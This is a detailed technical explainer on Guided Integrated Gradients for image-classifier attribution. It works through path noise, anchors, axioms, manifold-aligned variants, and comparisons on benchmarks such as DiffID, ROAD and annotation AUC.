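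The slope for x1 is 1 + 4·x2(1 − x2), and the slope for x2 is 4·x1(1 − 2·x2). On the straight line both features equal α, so

IG_1 = ∫₀¹ [1 + 4α(1 − α)] dα = 5/3

IG_2 = ∫₀¹ 4α(1 − 2α) dα = −2/3

The attributions sum to 1, as they should, but x2 gets −2/3 and x1 gets 2/3 too much. The slope for x2 is positive in the first half of the path, which contributes 1/6, and negative throughout the second half, which contributes −5/6. Near α = 0.77, the slopes for x1 and x2 are about 1.7 and −1.7. The output is flat there, but both attributions are changing quickly.

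The error comes from the last two terms of the expanded function, G = x1 + 4·x1·x2 − 4·x1·x2². At the input, these terms are 4 and −4, so they cancel in the output. Integrated gradients divides each term between the features in proportion to their exponents. It splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each feature, but it splits the −4 into −4/3 for x1 and −8/3 for x2. Together, the two terms therefore add 2/3 to the attribution for x1 and −2/3 to the attribution for x2.

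The error comes from interactions, so a different path can remove it. Suppose x2 moves first, as it does in Guided IG. While x1 is 0, the slope for x2 is 0, so moving x2 from 0 to 1 gives it an attribution of 0. The slope for x1 is then 1, so moving x1 from 0 to 1 gives it an attribution of 1.

### Other explanations of the noise

Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) list three explanations from earlier work: numerical error, the choice of baseline, and the curvature of the model's output surface.

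Numerical error can add noise, but it is not the only cause. The values 5/3 and −2/3 come from exact integrals, so more steps would not improve them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 points on each path for the goldfinch map, and the background was still bright even though the sum of the attributions appeared to have converged.

The baseline has a clearer effect, since a black baseline favours bright pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues (2019) show a photograph of a black beetle in which integrated gradients highlights the bright background and misses the centre of the beetle. Guided IG cannot fix this with the same baseline, because a pixel that is already black keeps the same value along the whole path and so receives no attribution.

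Kavak and Wachinger (2026) go further in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* and call path design overrated. They straightened curved paths from generative models (networks trained to produce realistic images) without changing the endpoints, and the attribution maps were as good or better. Averaging over straight paths from several random-noise baselines also worked better than averaging over the same number of irregular paths from one such baseline. These results weaken the general case for curved paths, but they are less direct evidence against Guided IG because neither the generative paths nor the irregular ones were chosen using the classifier's gradients.

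The curvature explanation comes from Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They made barely noticeable changes to photographs that left the network's output almost constant but made the attribution map resemble that of an unrelated image. For example, an altered picture of a dog received the map of a cat. The attack worked on all six explanation methods they tried, including integrated gradients.

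Their account starts from all the images that share one score, which form a surface. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so if the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way. In a ReLU network the surface has kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore computed explanations with each ReLU replaced by a smooth approximation, softplus:

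softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βx))

A smaller β gives a smoother network and provably lowers the limit on how much a small alteration can change the normalised gradient. Values of β around 1 worked well.

Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) agree with this account that the shape of the surface matters, but they propose a different remedy. Guided IG changes the path and leaves the network as it is, whereas smoothing explains a modified network that may not behave exactly like the one in use.

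A later explanation looks at each step of the path separately. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, split a step into a movement along the gradient and a movement at right angles to it. The second movement leaves the score unchanged to a first approximation, but multiplying it by the gradient still gives non-zero attributions to individual features. IDGI drops this part. If g is the gradient and d is the change in score over the step, feature i receives

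d × g_i² / (g_1² + g_2² + … + g_N²)

where N is the number of features. In the example G, this formula gives both features nothing near α = 0.77, where the score is flat. But it does not include how far a feature has moved, so a pixel that never changes can receive credit. IDGI also violates the linearity axiom.

IDGI's formula works on any path, including that of Guided IG, so it can be combined with the other methods. Yang and colleagues reported large improvements for three methods on 11 classifiers. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) repeated the tests on MobileNetV2 and the ResNet networks and found that IDGI improved on the original methods in most cases, but was more sensitive to step size.

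### The ideal path

If noise comes from steep slopes along the way, the best path is one that collects as little of them as possible. Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) express this as a quantity to minimize over all paths γ from the baseline to the input:

noise(γ) = Σ_i ∫₀¹ | ∂F(γ(α))/∂x_i × γ_i′(α) | dα

This is the formula for path attributions with absolute value signs inside the integral. Positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel, so changing a feature where the score has a steep slope in that feature always adds to the path's total. The total is at least the size of the change in score, and equals it only if no contribution moves the score in the direction opposite to the overall change.

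| Path for G | x1 | x2 | Total absolute contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5/3 | −2/3 | 8/3 |
| x1 first, then x2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Moving x2 first gives the minimum total of 1. Moving x1 first yields the same attributions, but moving x2 then raises the output by 1 and lowers it again, which adds 2 to the total. The straight line has a lower total than the x1-first path, even though its attributions are worse. The objective is therefore an imperfect proxy for clean attributions.

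Finding the best path for a real classifier would require knowing its score at every point of a space with 150,528 dimensions. This is infeasible, so Guided IG follows a greedy rule. At each step, it uses only the current gradient and moves the features whose partial derivatives have the smallest absolute values.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes such rules as heuristics and instead proposes geodesics, the shortest paths in a curved space whose geometry comes from the model.

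### The algorithm

Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) give pseudocode that amounts to the following steps.

1. Start at the baseline and set every attribution to zero. Add up the absolute differences between the baseline and the input over all features. This sum is the L1 distance, and with T steps, each step covers 1/T of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the target-class score at the current image.
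3. Among the features that have not yet reached their input values, select the 10% with the smallest gradients in absolute value.
4. Move the selected features towards their input values, each by the same fraction of its remaining distance, until the image has covered the step's share of the L1 distance. If the selected features all arrive before that, select the next 10% using the same gradient and continue.
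5. For every feature that moved, multiply its gradient by its movement and add the result to its attribution.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the image equals the input.

Kapishnikov and colleagues used 200 steps in their experiments, so each step covered 0.5% of the L1 distance. Each feature only moves towards its input value, so it always stays between its baseline and input values.

The table shows the algorithm running on the example G in four steps. The L1 distance from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 2, so each step covers 0.5. Because there are only two features, the algorithm selects one at a time.

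| Step | Image | Gradient for x1 | Gradient for x2 | Movement | Added to attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | x2 from 0 to 0.5 | 0 to x2 |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | 2 | 0 | x2 from 0.5 to 1 | 0 to x2 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | x1 from 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to x1 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | 1 | −2 | x1 from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to x1 |

In step 4 the gradient for x2 has reached −2, but x2 has already arrived and no longer moves, so it collects nothing.

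Some later descriptions of the rule are misleading. Sarpong and Commey state that the path follows the steepest slopes, which is the reverse of the published algorithm. *IG2* (2024) describes Guided IG as explicitly avoiding the part of the path where the output is saturated, but the rule uses only the slopes of individual features and never checks for saturation.

### What moving the steepest features last does

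Guided IG brings pixels with small gradients to their final values before those with large gradients. Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) show the effect for the class "flower pot". Halfway along the straight path, every pixel is at half its final brightness. Halfway along the Guided IG path, many of the less important pixels have already appeared, while those with large gradients are still close to black. The resulting map has less attribution outside the flower pot.

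Delaying a change to a background pixel reduces noise if the pixel's slope is steep only in certain intermediate images, because the pixel can change when its slope is small. A pixel whose slope is steep in every image still has to change eventually, and it receives a large attribution when it does.

The rule also affects genuine interactions. For the earlier function F(x1, x2) = x1(1 + x2), the slope for x2 is x1, which is 0 at the baseline. Guided IG therefore moves x2 first and attributes 2 to x1 and 0 to x2, compared with 1.5 and 0.5 on the straight line. Yet x2 does matter, since setting it back to 0 at the input halves the output from 2 to 1. The straight line also had no noise to avoid. Both slopes are positive between the baseline and the input, so every path on which the features only increase has a total absolute contribution of 2.

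At the baseline, G and F have the same gradient, (1, 0), so Guided IG treats them alike. This removes a false attribution in G but also a true one in F. A cleaner map can therefore come from discarding noise or from moving shared credit to the features that reach their input values last.

The rule can also choose a worse path than the straight line because it does not look ahead. One example is H(x1, x2) = x1 − ½(1 − x1)·x2, again from (0, 0) to (1, 1). H is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, and its gradient at the baseline is (1, −0.5). The slope for x2 is smaller in absolute value, so the rule changes x2 first.

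| Path for H | x1 | x2 | Total absolute contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG (x2 first) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Straight line | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| x1 first, then x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Moving x1 first would have reduced the slope for x2 to 0, but the gradient at the baseline does not reveal this.

The Guided IG path also passes through images that mix pixels from the photograph with pixels from the baseline. Such images made Sundararajan and colleagues wary of switching pixels one at a time. Forcing the path through anchor points on the straight line keeps the images closer to evenly faded ones.

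### SmoothGrad, Blur IG and XRAI

Three other methods reduce the noise without adapting the path to the model.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph many times, computes an attribution map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues designed it for gradients that fluctuate sharply between images that look identical, because averaging tends to cancel these fluctuations. They found that noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, with little visible improvement beyond 50 copies. When SmoothGrad is combined with integrated gradients, the path for each copy is still straight, so any noise that the maps share remains in the average.

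Blur IG replaces the straight line with progressively less blurred copies of the photograph. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, chose Gaussian blur because it destroys detail without creating new structure, whereas fading in from a random-noise image can create patterns absent from the photograph. The path starts from a heavily blurred copy, so the method needs no separate baseline image. The path depends on the photograph but not on the classifier, so it could still cross steep regions.

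XRAI keeps the attributions from integrated gradients and sums them over regions of the image. Kapishnikov and colleagues (2019) divide the image into overlapping segments, then repeatedly pick the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area. Positive and negative noise within a segment largely cancels. The researchers had found attributions for single pixels unreliable in simulations with two equally important pixels, where integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them an attribution of zero. Because XRAI ranks whole segments, it cannot show which pixels inside them mattered.

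SmoothGrad and XRAI can also use Guided IG instead of ordinary integrated gradients. Blur IG is an alternative to Guided IG, because each method prescribes its own path.

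## Settings, properties and measured performance of Guided Integrated Gradients

Besides a baseline, Guided IG needs three settings: the number of steps, the fraction of features to move in each step, and the number of anchors. Anchors are points on the straight path that the guided path must also pass through. Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used 200 steps and a fraction of 10%, and suggested 20 anchors as a reasonable default.

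### Steps, selected fraction and running time

The algorithm computes one gradient per step and uses it throughout that step, although the gradient changes as the features move. More steps make the movements smaller and reduce this error. Selecting a smaller fraction of the features at a time also brings the result closer to the ideal rule, which moves only those with the very lowest gradient. Moving features one at a time would be impractical for a photograph with 150,528 of them, so Kapishnikov and colleagues select 10%, or about 15,000, at once.

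Suppose these 15,000 features account for 10% of the total distance between the baseline and the photograph. With 200 steps, each step covers 0.5% of that distance. The selected features therefore move only 5% of the way to their final values before the algorithm computes a new gradient and selects again.

With a fraction of 100%, every feature moves in every step by the same share of its remaining distance. The path is then the straight line used by integrated gradients, which is therefore a special case of Guided IG.

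The guided path is usually longer than the straight one. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), moving one feature at a time covers a distance of 2, compared with 1.41 along the diagonal. With N features, the guided path can be up to √N times as long as the straight one, or 388 times for the photograph. A longer path can need more steps for the same accuracy.

Integrated gradients and Guided IG both compute one gradient per step, but only integrated gradients can batch the steps for a single photograph, because every image on its straight-line path is known in advance. In Guided IG, each image depends on the gradient at the previous one, so the steps must run in sequence, although different photographs can share a batch. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, timed both methods with 200 steps on a ResNet18 classifier. Integrated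 gradients took 0.97 seconds per photograph and Guided IG took 2.17.

### Anchors

Kapishnikov and colleagues had two reasons to keep the path near the straight line. A path that strays far from it is more likely to pass through images unlike anything in the training data, and a shorter path is cheaper to approximate. They expressed this as a second term in the quantity to minimize:

noise(γ) + λ × ∫₀¹ ‖γ(α) − γ_IG(α)‖ dα

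The first term is the noise, the total absolute contribution that Guided IG is designed to keep low. The integral adds up the path's distance from the straight line γ_IG. With λ = 0, only the first term matters, and a very large λ forces the path onto the straight line.

Anchors are a simple way to approximate this trade-off. With K anchors, the user divides the straight line into K + 1 equal segments, runs Guided IG on each segment and adds up the attributions. With a black baseline and one anchor, the path has to pass through the photograph at half brightness.

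The function F(x1, x2) = x1(1 + x2), from (0, 0) to (1, 1), shows the effect of anchors. Without anchors, x2 moves first, while its slope is 0, and receives an attribution of 0. With one anchor at (0.5, 0.5), x2 also moves first in the first segment and receives 0, then x1 rises to 0.5 with a slope of 1.5 and receives 0.75. In the second segment, x2 again moves first, but its slope is now 0.5 because x1 is 0.5, so it receives 0.25. Then x1 rises from 0.5 to 1 with a slope of 2 and receives another 1.

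| Path for x1(1 + x2) | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided IG, no anchors | 2 | 0 |
| Guided IG, 1 anchor | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 1.52 | 0.48 |
| Straight line | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Anchors therefore restore some of the attribution that guiding removes from x2, which affects the output jointly with x1. With 20 anchors, the attributions are almost the same as those from integrated gradients.

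Anchors can also bring the noise back. In the earlier example G(x1, x2) = x1 + 4·x1·x2(1 − x2), the feature x2 affects the output only at intermediate values, and Guided IG without anchors correctly gives it 0. An anchor at (0.5, 0.5) forces the path through the point where x2 is half faded and has its strongest effect. With very small steps, the attributions become 1.73 and −0.73, slightly worse than the straight line's 1.67 and −0.67. Kapishnikov and colleagues warn that the more anchors there are, the more likely one is to land in a region of steep slopes.

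Anchors in principle allow the segments to run in parallel, because the user can calculate where each segment starts and ends beforehand. The steps within each segment must still run one after another.

### Which axioms survive

Guided IG uses the model to choose its path, so the theorems about integrated gradients do not automatically apply to it. Kapishnikov and colleagues showed that it satisfies completeness, Sensitivity, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry, and left additivity, a part of linearity, for further study. The other entries below follow from the method's definition and the examples in this section.

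| Axiom | Satisfied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes, up to numerical error | It holds for any path along which the score is smooth enough |
| Sensitivity | Yes | If only one feature differs, that feature receives the whole change |
| Dummy | Yes | A feature without any effect has a slope of zero everywhere |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | The path depends only on the slopes of the overall function |
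| Non-decreasing positivity | Yes | Features only move towards their input values |
| Symmetry | Yes, if tied features move together | Interchangeable features keep equal values along the path |
| Linearity | No | Adding two functions can change the order in which features move |
| Affine scale invariance | No | Changing a feature's units changes the size of its gradient |

Sarpong and Commey mark implementation invariance as only conditional, because they think rewriting a network with different parameters could alter the gradients that determine the path. But these are gradients of the class score with respect to the pixels, so two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, wherever the gradients exist, and therefore the same paths.

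Sarpong and Commey also list linearity as satisfied, but a short calculation disproves this. Adding 3·x2 to the earlier function x1(1 + x2) makes the gradient at (0, 0) equal to (1, 3), so x1 now moves first. Its slope is 1 because x2 is still 0, so it receives an attribution of 1. Then x2 moves with a slope of 4 and receives 4.

| Function | Guided IG | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| x1(1 + x2) | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
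| 3·x2 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Sum of the two attributions above | (2, 3) | (1.5, 3.5) |
| x1(1 + x2) + 3·x2, computed directly | (1, 4) | (1.5, 3.5) |

To explain why a classifier preferred "cat" to "dog", a user can subtract the integrated gradients map for the dog logit from the map for the cat logit. The result is exactly the attributions for the difference between the two logits. This generally doesn't work with Guided IG, because each logit has its own path.

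The order in which the features move can also flip abruptly. If the added term is 0.99·x2 instead of 3·x2, x2 moves first and the attributions are (2, 0.99). If it is 1.01·x2, x1 moves first and the attributions are (1, 2.01). This small change in the function shifts one unit of credit from x1 to x2. Adding one anchor at the midpoint halves this shift.

Changing a feature's units can also change the attributions. In the function with 3·x2, suppose x2 runs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, with the formula adjusted to keep the outputs the same. The slope for x2 at the baseline falls from 3 to 0.3, so x2 moves first and the attributions change from (1, 4) to (2, 3). The effect should be small for photographs, since all pixels share nearly the same scale. The usual preprocessing for ImageNet divides the three colour channels by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Scaling would need more care in a table of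 patient data that mixes ages with blood counts.

### The dispute about symmetry

Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided Integrated Gradients satisfies symmetry by following two interchangeable features whose values are equal in the baseline and equal in the input. Because the features start with equal values, their gradients are also equal. The algorithm selects features with the smallest gradients, so it selects either both or neither. If it selects both, their values change at the same rate and remain equal. Their gradients and changes in value therefore match along the whole path, so their attributions are equal.

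Guided IG's path depends on gradients, but relabelling the features also relabels their gradients, so the algorithm selects the same features under their new names. The method is therefore permutation-equivariant, meaning that relabelling the features simply relabels the attributions. Sarpong and Commey argued in 2026 that the dependence on gradients removes this property, and concluded that Guided IG loses symmetry. They also mistakenly described the path as following the steepest slopes, but their conclusion would not follow even then, because features with equal slopes tie whether the algorithm selects the smallest slopes or the steepest.

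The proof depends on how the program handles ties. In the published pseudocode, the algorithm selects every feature whose gradient is at or below a cutoff, so tied features move together. For x1·x2, this gives each feature an attribution of 1/2. A program that sorted the features and took only the first would move x1 alone, and the attributions would be 0 and 1.

Rounding errors could have the same effect. For x1·x2, the slope for each input equals the value of the other. If x2 gets slightly ahead, its slope becomes the smaller one, so the algorithm keeps moving x2 until it reaches its final value. A tiny difference near the start could therefore give x1 nearly all the credit. The 2021 theorem is correct for exact arithmetic, but it may not hold for two nearly identical pixels in a real network.

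### Attributions on closed paths

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested Guided IG in three ways in 2021. Because no correct attribution was known, for one test they defined the ideal as the average attribution over all possible paths between two images. When the two images are the same, this average is zero for every feature, because each path's attributions cancel those of the reverse path.

One test compared Guided IG with integrated gradients on closed paths that ran from a photograph to one random point, then to another, and back to the photograph. Because each path ended where it began, the attributions from its three segments should add up to zero, and any other total counted as an error. Across 50 paths for each of 200 ImageNet photographs, the mean squared error of integrated gradients was 5.2 times that of Guided IG on MobileNet, 4.1 times on Inception and 3.6 times on ResNet.

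The result supports the claim that Guided IG collects less noise, but it is a limited test of accuracy, because a method that always returned zero would have no error. The outcome also depends on the shape of the closed path. On a path to a single point and straight back, integrated gradients has zero error because it follows the same line in both directions.

Guided IG can follow different paths between the same two points depending on the direction. For x1(1 + x2), the attributions from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are (2, 0). On the way back, the gradient starts at (2, 1), so x2 again moves first, now with a slope of 1, and the attributions are (−1, −1). Over the round trip, the attributions sum to (1, −1) instead of (0, 0).

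### Agreement with annotations

The second test used annotation AUC, which measures how well a map ranks the pixels inside a human-marked object above the rest. Kapishnikov and colleagues tested about 4,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three networks, 5,000 photographs from Open Images, and 165 photographs of the retina. For ImageNet and Open Images, they kept only photographs whose label was among the classifier's top five predictions. All methods that needed a baseline used a black one.

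The comparison methods included an edge detector and Grad-CAM. The edge detector ignores the classifier and scores each pixel by its contrast with its eight neighbours. Grad-CAM takes the grid of values in a network's last convolutional layer, weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score, adds up the channels and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retina |
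|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 10 anchors | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.850 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.690 | 0.615 | 0.865 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |
| XRAI with integrated gradients | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.793 |
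| XRAI with Guided IG, no anchors | 0.829 | 0.718 | 0.630 |
| XRAI with Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.819 | 0.719 | 0.831 |

On everyday photographs, Guided IG outperformed integrated gradients, though anchors slightly reduced the gain. On retina images, it scored below even the edge detector without anchors, but ten anchors were enough for it to outperform integrated gradients. One possible reason is that partly assembled retina images look very different from the photographs the classifier was trained on, a problem anchors were meant to limit. The setting that worked best on ImageNet is therefore not a safe choice for medical images.

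Grad-CAM scored higher than Guided IG on all three ImageNet networks, with values between 0.755 and 0.776. Its coarse maps tend to cover whole objects, which suits a metric that counts every pixel of the object. But it did worse than a random ranking on Open Images. The edge detector beat integrated gradients on that dataset without using the classifier, so a good annotation AUC is weak evidence of faithfulness.

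Without anchors, Guided IG with SmoothGrad scored about the same as integrated gradients with SmoothGrad. The score rose from 0.773 to 0.776 on Inception and fell from 0.781 to 0.776 on ResNet. Kapishnikov and colleagues suspect that Guided IG and SmoothGrad remove the same noise. With 20 anchors, the combination scored 0.795 on Inception and 0.799 on ResNet.

### The softmax information curve

The third test used the softmax information curve, which tracks the classifier's confidence as a blurred photograph regains detail. For this test, each method that uses a baseline averaged the maps it produced with a black baseline and a white one.

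| Method | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Open Images, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.694 |
| Blur IG | 0.501 | 0.560 | 0.659 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.516 | 0.550 | 0.634 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.546 | 0.584 | 0.701 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.551 | 0.592 | 0.734 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.662 |
| XRAI with integrated gradients | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.843 |
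| XRAI with Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.866 |

Anchors helped throughout this test, although they had slightly lowered the annotation AUC on everyday photographs. Without anchors, Guided IG did worse than integrated gradients on Open Images. Kapishnikov and colleagues wrote that Guided IG outperformed related methods in nearly every experiment. That claim is fair for the anchored version compared with other pixel-level path methods, but Grad-CAM did much better on ImageNet.

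The right number of anchors therefore depends on the metric. Using none suits maps meant to outline objects in everyday photographs, while using 40 suits maps meant to find the regions that restore the classifier's confidence. The recommended 20 is a compromise.

### Guiding the path through an autoencoder

Kim and colleagues object that anchors pull the path back towards the straight line that Guided IG is supposed to avoid, and they propose a different way to keep the intermediate images realistic. Natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, because neighbouring pixels vary together along edges and textures. Researchers call this part the data manifold and picture it as a curved surface. Guided IG breaks these patterns by changing some pixels but not their neighbours. The classifier was not trained on images like this, so its gradients may not be meaningful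 there.

A proof supports the argument. A step of length s that stays on a smooth surface ends at a distance from the surface's tangent plane of at most a constant times s². A step that points partly away from the tangent plane ends at a distance proportional to s. When s is small enough, this distance exceeds the limit for staying on the surface, so the step must leave it.

The proof does not depend on which pixels change, so it also applies to the straight line, where fading every pixel equally may not follow the surface either. It also assumes that the step starts from a natural image, and a black baseline is hardly one. The argument gives a reason to distrust most paths through pixel space, but no reason to distrust Guided IG more than integrated gradients.

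Manifold-Aligned Guided IG uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of latent numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. Changing one latent number usually changes many pixels together, so that the result still resembles the images the autoencoder was trained on.

1. Encode the baseline and the photograph, and start from the baseline's latent numbers.
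2. Decode the current latent numbers into an image, and compute the gradient of the target-class probability with respect to each latent number.
3. Select the 5% of latent numbers with the smallest gradients in absolute value, and move each of them part of the way towards its value for the photograph.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the last of the 200 steps remains. That step goes directly to the photograph, however much distance is left.
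5. Put the real baseline and the real photograph in place of their decoded versions at the two ends of the path.
6. For each pixel, multiply the gradient at every image by the pixel's change to the next image, and add up the products.

The method guides the path in latent space but still assigns attributions to pixels. Step 5 is necessary because no autoencoder reproduces an image perfectly. Without this step, the attributions would add up to the change in score between two reconstructions.

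Kim and colleagues checked whether the new method made the intermediate images more realistic. For ImageNet and ResNet18, they measured the share of images on the path that were close to real photographs in the classifier's internal representation. This share was 40% for Guided IG and 57% for the new method. The distance from the overall distribution of real photographs improved by only 0.3%. Both comparisons were between the two guided methods, so we cannot tell from them whether Guided IG's path strays further from real photographs than the straight line does.

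### DiffID results and the role of the autoencoder

The main comparison used DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, on three datasets and three classifiers. The test sets contained 370 photographs of cats and dogs, 500 of flowers and 500 from ImageNet.

| Dataset and classifier | Integrated gradients | Guided IG | Manifold-Aligned Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet18 | 0.3790 | 0.3634 | 0.4637 |
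| Pets, VGG16 | 0.5255 | 0.5556 | 0.5913 |
| Pets, InceptionV1 | 0.3438 | 0.3586 | 0.4309 |
| Flowers, ResNet18 | 0.1769 | 0.1891 | 0.2389 |
| Flowers, VGG16 | 0.3184 | 0.2542 | 0.3458 |
| Flowers, InceptionV1 | 0.2551 | 0.2551 | 0.3131 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.1358 | 0.2536 | 0.2707 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.2469 | 0.2842 | 0.3262 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV1 | 0.2020 | 0.2771 | 0.3280 |

Guided IG clearly outperformed integrated gradients on ImageNet, where its creators had also tested it. On the other datasets, the advantage mostly disappeared. Integrated gradients performed better on pets with ResNet18 and on flowers with VGG16, and the two methods tied on flowers with InceptionV1. Kim and colleagues ran Guided IG with the 2021 settings of 200 steps and a 10% fraction. They did not report an anchored version, which might have changed some of these results.

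The manifold-aligned version scored higher than both in every row, though IG2, another path method, beat it for pets with VGG16, scoring 0.6075. On a larger sample of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, the manifold-aligned version scored 0.2670, compared with 0.2532 for Guided IG and 0.1538 for integrated gradients. Most of the improvement over integrated gradients in this test therefore came from guiding the path, and the autoencoder added little. Guided IG had the better (lower) deletion score, at 0.0680 against 0.0760 for the manifold-aligned version.

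The choice of autoencoder can reverse the ranking. The table uses the autoencoder from an image generator trained on ImageNet. For ImageNet with ResNet18, replacing it with the autoencoder from the image generator Kandinsky 2.1 lowered DiffID to 0.2360, and the one from Stable Diffusion v1-1 gave 0.2467. Both scored below ordinary Guided IG, at 0.2536. Users cannot pick the best autoencoder by reconstruction error, because Kandinsky's had the lowest error of the four tested. Kim and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder's training images should resemble the photographs under study. This could be a serious obstacle for specialised medical images.

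The method is also slower, taking 5.10 seconds per photograph compared with 2.17 for Guided IG. Its insertion scores on ImageNet remain below those of Grad-CAM and of methods that directly search for the pixels that most affect the prediction.

### Two scores for the same test

Kim and the same three co-authors published a second paper in 2026, on Spectral Integrated Gradients, with a different result for Guided IG. It reports a DiffID of 0.4709 for pets with VGG16, while the manifold paper gives 0.5556. Both papers report using 200 steps, a 10% fraction and a baseline of zeros.

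| Pets, VGG16 | Integrated gradients | Guided IG | Lead of Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold-Aligned Guided IG paper | 0.5255 | 0.5556 | 0.0301 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients paper | 0.5258 | 0.4709 | −0.0549 |

Most of the discrepancy between the two papers comes from the deletion score of Guided IG, which is 0.0333 in one and 0.0841 in the other. Their scores for integrated gradients agree almost exactly, so a different classifier or set of photographs is unlikely to be the cause. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. Until someone repeats the test, its results cannot count as evidence for or against Guided IG.

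The two papers also label their third classifier for pets differently. One calls it InceptionV1 and the other InceptionV3, but both report the same score for integrated gradients and the same score for Guided IG, to four decimal places. Two different networks are very unlikely to produce the same scores, so at least one label is probably wrong. The broader pattern is more reliable, because in both papers Guided IG beats integrated gradients on ImageNet and loses to it on flowers with VGG16.

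### How the removal of pixels changes the scores

Even a reproducible DiffID score depends on what replaces the removed pixels, a choice separate from the attribution map. A program cannot delete a pixel from a photograph, so it has to overwrite it with, for example, black, the average colour or a blurred copy. Sarpong and Commey list this dependence as the main weakness of insertion and deletion scores, noting that the insertion curve depends on the starting image and the deletion curve on the replacement value.

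A picture with two pixels shows how much this can matter. Pixel A is white (value 1) and pixel B is black (value 0). Suppose a classifier detects contrast, and its probability for the target class is 0.9 times the difference between the two values. Both pixels are equally necessary, but the two attribution maps rank them in opposite orders.

| Replacement value | DiffID if A ranks first | DiffID if B ranks first |
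|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| White (1) | 0 | 0.9 |

When the replacement is black, overwriting A destroys the contrast, while overwriting B changes nothing because B is already black, so the map that ranks A first gets a perfect result. With white, the result reverses, and with grey the two maps tie. Taking the difference between the insertion and deletion scores does not cancel the effect, because the replacement value shifts both scores in favour of the same map.

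Half-erased real photographs look unnatural, and the pattern of overwritten pixels can also reveal information. If a map removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole is bird-shaped, and the classifier may still recognise the bird.

ROAD, an evaluation method from 2022, addresses this problem by filling in the removed pixels in a way designed to hide the shape of the removed area. Its overall score is the model's average confidence when the least important pixels are removed first, minus its average confidence when the most important are removed first. A higher score is better, as with DiffID. Kim and colleagues report both scores for the same methods on ImageNet in the Spectral Integrated Gradients paper.

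| Classifier | DiffID, integrated gradients | DiffID, Guided IG | ROAD, integrated gradients | ROAD, Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.1589 | 0.2507 | 0.1511 | 0.1757 |
| VGG16 | 0.2404 | 0.2813 | 0.2068 | 0.1959 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.1916 | 0.3027 | 0.2132 | 0.2557 |

Under ROAD, Guided IG's lead shrinks from 0.0918 to 0.0246 on ResNet18 and from 0.1111 to 0.0425 on InceptionV3. On VGG16, Guided IG falls behind by 0.0109. ROAD scores varied by at most 0.003 between random seeds, so randomness in how it fills in removed pixels does not explain the reversal. Guided IG's advantage had been clearest on ImageNet, and part of it appears to come from how the standard test removes pixels. The results for pets and flowers have not been checked with ROAD.

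The ROAR procedure uses retraining to deal with the unnatural look of half-erased pictures. Researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training image and train a new classifier on what remains. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels carried information that the new classifier could not get from the remaining ones. ROAR requires a lot of computation, and it tests how useful the pixels are to a new classifier rather than how much the original classifier relied on them.

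Metrics that leave the photograph intact don't require a choice of what to replace pixels with, but they measure agreement with human annotations. Kim and colleagues counted how often the pixel with the highest attribution lay inside the object's box on ImageNet. For Guided IG the rate was 61% on ResNet18 and 62% on InceptionV3, compared with 56% on both for integrated gradients. On VGG16 integrated gradients again scored higher, at 63% to 58%. They also measured how much the highlighted area overlapped with the box, and Guided IG scored lower on all three classifiers. A sparse map covers little of a box even when every highlighted pixel lies inside it, so the lower overlap may partly reflect the cleaner maps that Guided IG was designed to produce.

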